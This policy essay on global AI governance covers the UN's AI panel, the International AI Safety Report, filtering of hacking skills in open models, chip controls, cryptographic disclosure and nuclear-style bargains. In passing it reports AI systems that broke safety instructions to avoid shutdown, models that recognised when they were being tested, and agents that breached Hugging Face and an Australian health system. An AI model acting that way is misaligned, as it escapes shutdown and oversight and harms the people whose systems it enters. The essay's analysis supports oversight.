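Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for an AI panel, in 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors, who work unpaid. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, they received 78,007 comments, or about 333 per author.

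Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers, discussing each sentence until nobody objects. The authors can reject any wording that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing its chapters.

The main benefit of this procedure is that once a government has agreed to a sentence, it cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists. Even so, two months after governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

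Governments can also remove content during approval. In 2014, they cut graphs from a summary because the graphs showed emissions by countries' income group. The information stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

The biggest drawback is how long assessments take. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and one at the equivalent body for biodiversity takes three. Long cycles allow thorough review, but political disputes have made the IPCC's approval sessions increasingly difficult.

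The same procedure would work badly for AI. If a summary said that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI systems, the United States or China could hold up that sentence for days, or accept it only in a weaker form. After a six-year cycle, the finding would also be about models that hardly anyone still used.

### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. It had promised such a panel a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. During the negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution left most of the Panel's working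 rules undecided.

The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve in a personal capacity. Eight come from African countries, and the United States, China and Germany have two each. Four work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments want to protect the Panel from the industry. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

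The Panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven domains: AI science; uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. No government had to approve the text. Members broadly agree with the findings, but none has to endorse every point.

#### Harms to people

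The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that many systems used for decisions about people are too opaque for those people to get justice or hold anyone responsible. It also found growing evidence that poorly designed or tested systems contribute to discrimination. These findings are broad, and the report's most striking figures are about other harms, such as the estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries whose images have been turned into sexualised deepfakes.

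The claimant's national regulator might get more use from two other findings. An analysis of over 700 decisions by European data protection authorities has led to a practical method for assessing effects on human rights. The Panel also found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, but very little evidence about which of them work.

#### Catastrophic risk

The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Their abilities are also growing quickly. The best score on 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

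The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous organisms, but the Panel could not say how likely this is to lead to a deliberate pandemic.

In September the Panel published a brief on how AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of a system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that all three were present. A real breach is more convincing than a laboratory test, which sceptics can call artificial, but one case cannot show how often such failures will happen. The Panel sensibly neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassuring.

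#### Equitable access

The Panel's work on access combined figures on how concentrated AI development is with evidence about what helps. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. More than 1,000 languages have the social and digital foundations to be included in AI systems, but most models work well in only a few. One machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

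Access to a model does not guarantee a benefit either. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but worse in a later assessment. A tutoring version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did less harm to later results.

The Panel's November brief on capacity building is more practical and describes three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the Panel's finding that data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment. The Panel also found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with rented compute and carefully chosen local data, which supports the university department's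 plan to adapt a small model. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the brief also recommends test sets made with native speakers, which can reveal weak safeguards as well as poor performance.

The Panel goes too far in suggesting that countries could avoid many AI risks by using narrower systems while safeguards for frontier models are put in place. Narrower systems may protect a hospital from an unreliable chatbot, but they would not protect the country from a pathogen or cyberattack that someone else's frontier model helped create.

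### The International AI Safety Report

A narrower scientific assessment already existed. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, February 2026) reviewed the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control of the text.

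| | IPCC | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | Abilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Governments' role | Nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve summaries | Appoint members | Nominate advisers |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year | About one year |
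| Main forum | UN climate talks | UN Global Dialogue | AI summits |

The two AI assessments agree that abilities are advancing faster than safeguards, and that outsiders depend too much on what developers choose to disclose. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on incomplete evidence or wait until it may be too late. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Bengio helped to lead both and the UN Panel cites the safety report for several of these points, including the dilemma.

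The safety report and the UN Panel differ mainly in depth and breadth. The safety report gives whole sections to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, so it is more useful to a government preparing for a disaster. It offers little to a ministry that wants to know whether AI will help its farmers or teachers. The UN Panel covers both these risks and AI's benefits, but it is not allowed to discuss military AI. It interprets this limit as also excluding malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military, so it can study a terrorist's use of AI more freely than a state weapons programme.

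Both also go out of date. In July the UN Panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. By November METR's estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months. An annual report can still be useful despite an error of that size if shorter briefs correct it. The brief on the Hugging Face breach appeared less than three months after the breach ended, but such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

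### What the Global Dialogue can do with the findings

The resolution that created the Panel also created the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Panel presents its annual report. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet there to discuss cooperation and share what has worked, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, inspect developers or fund computing centres.

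Its first session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador's and Estonia's UN ambassadors. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. By either count, the session was far broader than the Bletchley summit.

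The Panel presented its report on the first day, only two full working days after publication. That is very little time for a small ministry without AI specialists to study it. Publishing a month earlier would help more than adding another chapter.

The session produced a summary by the co-chairs, which describes where views seemed to be converging but is not binding. CADE lists its recurring themes as closing the gap in access, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. The summary also includes calls for more investment in compute and data. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Panel has said it will take on new tasks that governments set. A group of countries could, for instance, ask the Panel for a brief on welfare software or on protecting models from theft.

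### Is the Panel too broad?

One objection to a broad panel is that it draws attention away from catastrophic risk. Dividing the 40 members equally among the seven domains would give each domain about six, and the six covering security would also have to cover the environment. The Panel's July list of possible briefs included the environment, child safety, courts and space, but not biological weapons or loss of control. Catastrophic risk is also missing from CADE's list of the Dialogue's main themes, although safety was on the agenda.

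The Panel's record so far is better than this objection suggests. It chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief, which it published as world leaders gathered in New York. In the executive summary of its July report, it also said that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks could lead to catastrophic outcomes. Bengio's influence as co-chair may partly explain this emphasis, which might not last under a successor. The Panel's broad scope has probably reduced the depth of its work more than it has reduced publicity for catastrophic risk.

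The opposite worry is that most countries would stay out of a panel concerned only with catastrophe. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Dialogue, said that developing countries fear falling so far behind that they can never catch up. A government with that fear has little reason to send its few experts to a meeting about risks from models it cannot build.

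The turnout in Geneva is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. Nearly every country belongs to the UN and might have sent a delegation even if the meeting had covered only safety. The International AI Safety Report also has advisers from several developing countries, including Kenya and India, despite its narrow scope.

How much these countries' absence would matter depends on what the findings are used for. A short technical report that both American and Chinese experts trusted might be more useful than a broad one for an agreement to restrain frontier development. Protecting dangerous models from theft takes much wider cooperation, and other countries are more likely to listen to a panel that also helps with their own concerns.

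There is therefore a good case for keeping both assessments and dividing the work. The UN Panel could rely on the safety report for most of the technical evidence on frontier models and explain what it means for countries without a frontier developer. It could then give more time to questions that existing research neglects. Most studies of AI's economic effects, for example, cover formal jobs and come from large firms and rich countries, while two thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. The Panel can point out such gaps, but its mandate is to review research, so someone else will have to fund new studies.

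## Where do safety, transparency and access conflict?

Governments rarely have to choose between reducing harms to people, preventing catastrophe and widening access when they gather facts about AI, but they often do when they act on those facts. If a hospital can download and adapt a model, so can criminals, and a public warning about a weakness may teach some readers how to exploit it. Some of these conflicts come from the technology, while others arise because governments have given one organisation two incompatible jobs.

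### What filtering can achieve

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Before publishing the weights, it removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept ordinary programming tasks. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at breaking into software as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack.

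Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test. The model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code an attacker chose. The table uses results from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
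| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filter, never released | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filter lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, but further training had raised it by 57 points since July. Filtering undid about a sixth of that gain, or roughly two weeks of progress at that pace. Many attackers would hardly notice the difference. For example, if a network had two independent flaws of this kind and the attacker needed only one, the chance of success would fall from 99 to 96 per cent.

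Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model still scored higher. But the same figures show how little one careful developer can achieve alone. Attackers can choose the least restricted model, so this is a weakest-link problem.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the released Kimi model against Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, on simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one network Kimi completed the attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos in two. That difference is too small to show which model is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. However, the networks had no human defenders, and neither model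 broke into the hardest one.

Filtering training data probably works better when the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then resisted being taught the missing knowledge with 300 million tokens of text, and their general abilities did not suffer. But they could still use the knowledge if someone supplied it in a prompt. Hacking is harder to filter out, because most of what a model needs to understand how programs fail comes from understanding how they work.

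Publishing weights also has benefits, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among them. Moonshot argues that open models help people who check old software that rarely gets a security review. A filter also takes very little away from legitimate users. Kimi scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A university adapting the model for medical questions does not need its hacking skills.

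The best way to handle this conflict is to control when models are released. In July AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and its latest results suggest that the gap has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure. Software makers could use the best closed models during those months to find and fix flaws in their software. Developers could also let an independent institute test a model before they publish its weights. AISI published its comparison about a month after the weights came out, when nobody could recall them.

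A delay of a few months may be long enough to repair a web browser but not an old hospital scanner, and software updates can't protect people from a new pathogen. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make such a pathogen, its developer should keep the weights private, even though the university could then not adapt the model. No international body can currently require developers to run these tests or delay a release.

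### Chip controls and the countries in between

Governments can also try to keep dangerous abilities from rivals by denying them computing power. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

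US restrictions aimed at China may well force a company in a third country to change its business. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents half of its chips to a Chinese developer and spends $1.50 an hour on each chip, whether or not anyone uses it. If the developer leaves and nobody replaces it, the centre must earn $3 an hour on each chip it still rents out to cover its costs. At first the owner may cut prices to fill the empty half, which would help local researchers. But investors will be slower to fund the next data centre in a country where the US government can bar some of the largest customers.

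Countries that are neither rivals nor close allies of the United States may also lose out, because many of them rely on Chinese open-weight models and a developer with fewer chips will probably release good ones less often. The same delay gives defenders more time but leaves the university with an older model. It is also uncertain how well the controls work. The Decoder reported that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips.

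The United States has begun to restrict access to models as well as chips. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, according to Martin. Even the EU had to wait months for Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). Kimi's weights were public by November, so the restriction delayed foreigners' access to this kind of hacking ability by about five months. The delay may have been valuable, but it was short and must be weighed against the resentment of allies.

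Blomquist and colleagues warned that American restrictions announced in January 2025 could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". One of that month's measures, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let 18 close allies buy chips fairly freely and limited most other countries to about 50,000 advanced chips each over three years. It would also have exempted orders of up to about 1,700 chips from the limit, which is one way a government could soften the effect. Running all year, 1,700 chips would supply about 370 times the 40,000 chip-hours the university department could afford.

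The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply with it, but the exemption was a good idea. A university needs a few chips and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands, so an export control can stop the developer without affecting the university. Exporting states could also publish the conditions for a licence and let an outside body certify data centres that check their customers. A government in Africa or South-East Asia would then at least know what it had to do. It would still have no say over the conditions unless exporting states agreed to share that decision, and the United States shows no sign of wanting to.

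### Who should hear about a broken code?

Security researchers usually favour openness because experts can trust a system only if many people have tried to break it. But publishing a weakness may also help attackers, especially if users cannot fix it quickly.

In December 2026 this conflict became a practical problem for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic (2026) announced, jointly with OpenAI, that while testing unreleased models the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

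Some others heard before the details were public. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the head of Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, said the company had received a briefing. But EU officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. Ayna.az's *Avropa yeni kibertəhlükəsizlik təhdidlərindən qorxur* (2026), citing Politico, quotes the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel asking whether he would ever be able to see the algorithms. No international organisation is known to have received an early warning.

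The secrecy had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes seemingly mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

But telling everyone the details would also have been reckless. Suppose each organisation that knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it within a year. The chance of a leak is then about 10 per cent if ten organisations know it, and about 86 per cent if all 193 members of the United Nations do. Some of those governments would also like to use the weakness themselves.

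Several existing bodies might have received a warning, but none suits the task well.

| Body | Who would have heard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI testing institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya | Tests AI and has no procedure for secret warnings about cryptography |
| FIRST, an association of computer emergency teams | Hundreds of teams in governments and companies | Good at coordinating repairs, but too large for a secret that must last years |
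| UN directory of cyber contact points | More than 100 states | Passes messages between governments and has no experts to check them |
| International Telecommunication Union | Nearly every state | Includes rival intelligence powers |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Anyone who follows its work | Can change internet standards, but works in public |

The best reply is to separate the advice from the method. It is safe to tell every government at the same time to move to the new standards. A small group of cryptographers from several countries could examine the evidence, confirm that the threat is real and agree on a date for publishing the evidence. They might not need the full method, because they could give the companies a smaller version of the mathematical problem and check the answer.

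Such a group would have to work faster than most international committees. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Software makers prepared repairs in secret for months and released them on the same day, but details of the flaw leaked about two weeks later. Replacing cryptography takes much longer, and Britain's deadline for doing so in its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that other laboratories are also advancing, so the group would not know how long its head start would last.

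The restrictions have since extended to tools as well as findings. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using its models for work on breaking encryption. This may slow criminals, but it also takes away a tool that independent cryptographers could have used to check official claims.

### Do safety rules favour those already ahead?

A safety rule can widen the gap between companies because much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a supplier of high-risk systems without a quality-management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up under the proposed AI Act. Even the lower figure is more than the €170,000 it cost to develop their example AI product. A company with 50 such products could spread the €193,000 across them and pay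 less than €4,000 for each.

Those figures are forecasts, but there is evidence from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. Because the websites mostly dropped small suppliers, the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. The number of suppliers had largely recovered by the end of the year, so the shock to small firms may not last, though a new company that gave up in the meantime would not benefit.

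Late-entrant countries have a further disadvantage because their developers must pay foreign auditors if there are no accredited ones at home, and the rules probably reflect other countries' products and laws.

Computing thresholds are the simplest remedy when the rules concern catastrophic risk. The university's adaptation of a small model takes 4.2 × 10^20 calculations, about one 2,400th of the 10^24 at which Trager and colleagues suggested that licensing might begin. The university would need no licence, and almost no new company would need one either. But someone could also retrain a powerful open model for a harmful purpose while staying below the threshold. Regulators therefore have to consider what the original model can do as well as how much computing the new developer adds.

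Thresholds help less with harms to people, because a cheap program can still stop thousands of benefit payments. The ozone agreement gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out most of the harmful chemicals, and money to help them do it. A similar delay for welfare software would leave claimants in poorer countries unprotected for a decade. Donors would do better to pay for shared testing laboratories and model documents, so that small suppliers can meet the same standard at a lower cost.

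### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics fear that discussion of catastrophic risk takes attention away from people AI is already harming. In June 2023, *Nature* argued in an editorial that talk of an AI doomsday was a distraction from real risks. If so, people already harmed by AI, such as some benefits claimants, lose out when ministers discuss runaway AI.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

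Erich Grunewald looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in 2023, when catastrophic risk suddenly became prominent. He examined new policies, internet searches, the social media following of prominent critics of AI harms, and funding for organisations that work on those harms, and found little sign of damage to any of them. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because the launch of ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI topics, which could have hidden some crowding out.

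Both studies mostly concern public interest, and a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a committee can discuss them. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found in 2023 that as attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. This difference probably matters for an international body because it mostly distributes attention, as meeting time and staff.

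At least one institution has also dropped work on present harms. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on national security and crime. That is not quite the same as fear of runaway AI, but it still meant that a more frightening subject replaced work on discrimination.

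On this evidence, the crowding-out claim seems plausible for individual organisations but wrong about the public. Crowding out can also work in the other direction, as it did when development and access took over the agenda of the AI summits. Separate budgets and staff are a good safeguard. The EU's AI Act, for instance, mostly leaves high-risk uses such as welfare scoring to national authorities, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises the most powerful general-purpose models, so neither has to give up its work when the other has an emergency.

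### Promoting and policing the same technology

An organisation that must both spread and restrain a technology has a more serious conflict. Finding the technology unsafe makes it harder to spread, so staff have a reason to check its safety less carefully. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a new agency. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and Japan created a separate regulator.

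The International Atomic Energy Agency still combines nuclear assistance with safeguards. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) found that states which received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Some of those governments may have asked for help because they already wanted weapons, so the help did not necessarily cause them to seek weapons. But an agency that measures its success by the number of projects it supports may be slow to suspect the states it helps.

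Similar combinations already exist in AI. The US Department of Commerce runs the programme to export American AI and administers the chip controls. If it rejects a foreign government's application for chips, that government cannot easily tell whether the reason was security or commerce. Staff of the World AI Cooperation Organization would find it awkward to warn members about a Chinese model that the organization's matching service had just helped to sell.

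The American response to the cryptography findings raises the same worry about intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American secrets and tries to read other countries' secrets, so it can gain from a weakness that stays unrepaired. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the laboratories' research in this field and proposed a "first look" at future findings. The agency replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own systems. They would have reason to worry even if the NSA were acting entirely in good faith, because they cannot check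 whether it is.

The table separates what is inherent in each conflict from what a better division of work could change.

| Conflict | What no institution can remove | What a better division of work could change |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights and misuse | Nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it | Developers judge the safety of their own releases |
| Chip controls and access | The same chips serve universities and rival powers | One department both sells AI abroad and decides who may buy chips |
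| Openness and attack | Details of a weakness help attackers to exploit it | An agency that breaks codes controls warnings about broken codes |
| Safety rules and late entrants | Careful testing costs money | Each small supplier pays for its own tests and documents |
| Catastrophe and present harms | Officials have limited time | Both subjects compete for one team and one budget |

Ho and colleagues propose one institution for access to AI and another for standards and monitoring, which avoids the worst of these combinations. But a regulator that never works with developers may not understand their models, and a poor country may have to split its few experts between two organisations. An existing body could get much of the benefit of separation by giving the inspectors who test models their own head, budget and right to publish, so that the staff who distribute models cannot quietly overrule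 them.

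## Where does progress on one problem help the others?

Governments that want other countries to accept limits on dangerous AI could offer them useful AI in return. Ho and colleagues, Belfield, and Trager and colleagues all include a version of this exchange in their plans. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, with more than fifty years of results to learn from.

### The nuclear bargain

States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them or seek help in making them, and agree in Article III to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can help others develop it to do so, with particular regard to developing countries.

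Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no figures, so a country cannot tell how much help it should get in return for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund depends on voluntary contributions and has a target of roughly €100 million a year. Shared equally among the 150 or so countries it helps, that is less than €700,000 each. Much of the money supports uses such as cancer treatment and crop breeding.

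Offers of civilian nuclear technology did not always stop states from building weapons. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nuclear suppliers agreed in 2008 to trade with India anyway. North Korea joined in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors, but it never received them and went on to build a bomb. The approach worked better with South Korea, which ratified the treaty in 1975 when Canada made this a condition of selling it a reactor. South Korea later gave up its secret weapons programme, partly because of American pressure and protection.

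Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons programmes more likely. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. Brown and Kaplow's study of IAEA projects reached a similar conclusion, but its main finding concerned help with the fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

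Neither study can fully separate the effect of assistance from the recipients' own motives. Suppliers choose whom to help, and Fuhrmann argued in a later book, *Atomic Assistance*, that they favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. Many such countries have their own reasons to want nuclear weapons. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. Kroenig's research traces the danger to sensitive help, such as enrichment technology, a much narrower category than civilian cooperation.

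Miller (2017) makes the fullest opposing case in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. The table regroups his lists of countries that had nuclear power programmes or sought nuclear weapons up to 2009. It leaves out countries that began seeking weapons before 1954, when nuclear power was not yet an option.

| Group | States |
|---|---|
| Had a nuclear power programme and never sought weapons | 28 |
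| Began a power programme, then sought weapons | 5 |
| Sought weapons, then began a power programme | 5 |
| Sought weapons without a power programme | 7 |

Of the 33 states that had a nuclear power programme before any attempt to get nuclear weapons, 5 (about 15 per cent) later tried to get them. Of these, only Argentina had a working power reactor by then, and scholars still debate whether it wanted a bomb. Miller also found no statistically significant difference between states with and without a power programme.

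He gives two reasons. First, foreign intelligence agencies watch a country more closely if it builds reactors, so a weapons programme is harder to hide there. Iraq, by contrast, had no power programme, and it came within a few years of a crude weapon in the early 1990s with little foreign notice. Second, a country with reactors has more to lose from sanctions, because 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes but only 12 made the fuel rods that most reactors need.

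Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, since Miller studied power stations and Fuhrmann studied every kind of civilian nuclear help. The size of the risk also matters. In Miller's lists, 17 states began seeking nuclear weapons over 56 years. With an average of about 140 states, that is roughly a 0.2 per cent chance per state per year, or 4 per cent over 20 years. If civilian help doubled the yearly chance, the 20-year chance would be about 8 per cent. That is a serious increase for a weapon that can destroy a city, but most recipients would still never seek one.

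### Which AI help is hardest to misuse?

The nuclear record suggests asking how much closer any offer of AI would bring the recipient to something dangerous, and whether the supplier could later withhold something the recipient still needs. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues divide possible help into resources such as compute and data, access to AI systems, and a share of the profits. They warn that some forms of help could spread dangerous capabilities. The table breaks these categories down further and adds training.

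| Help | How someone could misuse it | Can the supplier stop it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Local-language data and test questions | Hardly at all | No |
| Training for people who test models | By learning how to defeat safeguards | No, but the skills go out of date |
| Use of a model on the developer's computers | By getting past the safeguards | Yes, at once |
| Time on a shared regional computer | By retraining an open model to do harm | Yes, if the operator checks what users run |
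| Chips to keep | In the same way, with less supervision | Only by refusing to replace them |
| Weights of a frontier model | In almost any way, after removing the safeguards | No |
| A share of AI profits | By buying any of the above | Only future payments |

Data, test questions and training are the safest things for a supplier to give, and they are also what the university department most needs. But the supplier cannot take them back, so they would give it little means of enforcing a promise. A supplier can cut off access to a hosted model immediately, which makes that access a strong incentive to keep a promise but a poor basis for a country's health service.

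Shared computers are a reasonable compromise, because member states could agree in advance on the grounds for suspending a user and let an independent panel hear appeals. Limiting the number of chips would not be enough to make them safe. At the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a pool of 1,000 chips would need about eight years for a training run of 10^26 calculations, which is too slow to build a frontier model. But the same pool could adapt a small model in about 18 minutes, including for harmful uses, so the operator would need to know who its users are and keep records of what they run.

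A bigger difficulty is that the countries that most need access are rarely the ones whose restraint matters most. The United States and China will not stop racing in return for training courses. Zambia could promise not to build a frontier model, but it could not afford one anyway. Its promise would matter more as models became cheaper to train, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered more once dozens of states could have built a bomb.

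Poorer countries have other things to offer now. They can protect copies of dangerous models from theft, refuse to host unlicensed data centres, report incidents and test models in languages that the developers do not speak. Giving them access to AI in return for this help is a realistic bargain. It would address the weakest-link part of catastrophic risk but would not change the race between the leading powers.

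### Reporting accidents across borders

Incident reporting needs no such bargain, because victims, researchers and governments can all use the same information. Without it, months can pass before a company notifies the responsible agency, as happened when OpenAI reported the June 2026 Medicare breach to Services Australia only in September.

OpenAI's email was also easy to underestimate. According to Information Age, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that had let a model run instructions on the server without a password, read program files and create a small test file. OpenAI added that a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Services Australia's staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. A standard form with a box for "someone has already used this flaw" might have saved them several days.

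*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported Albanese's anger at the delay. OpenAI apologised on 28 September, and Albanese then called the company constructive and open (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. But a country should not have to rely on the goodwill of the company that broke into its systems.

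Nuclear safety had a similar failure in 1986. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it took effect the following month.

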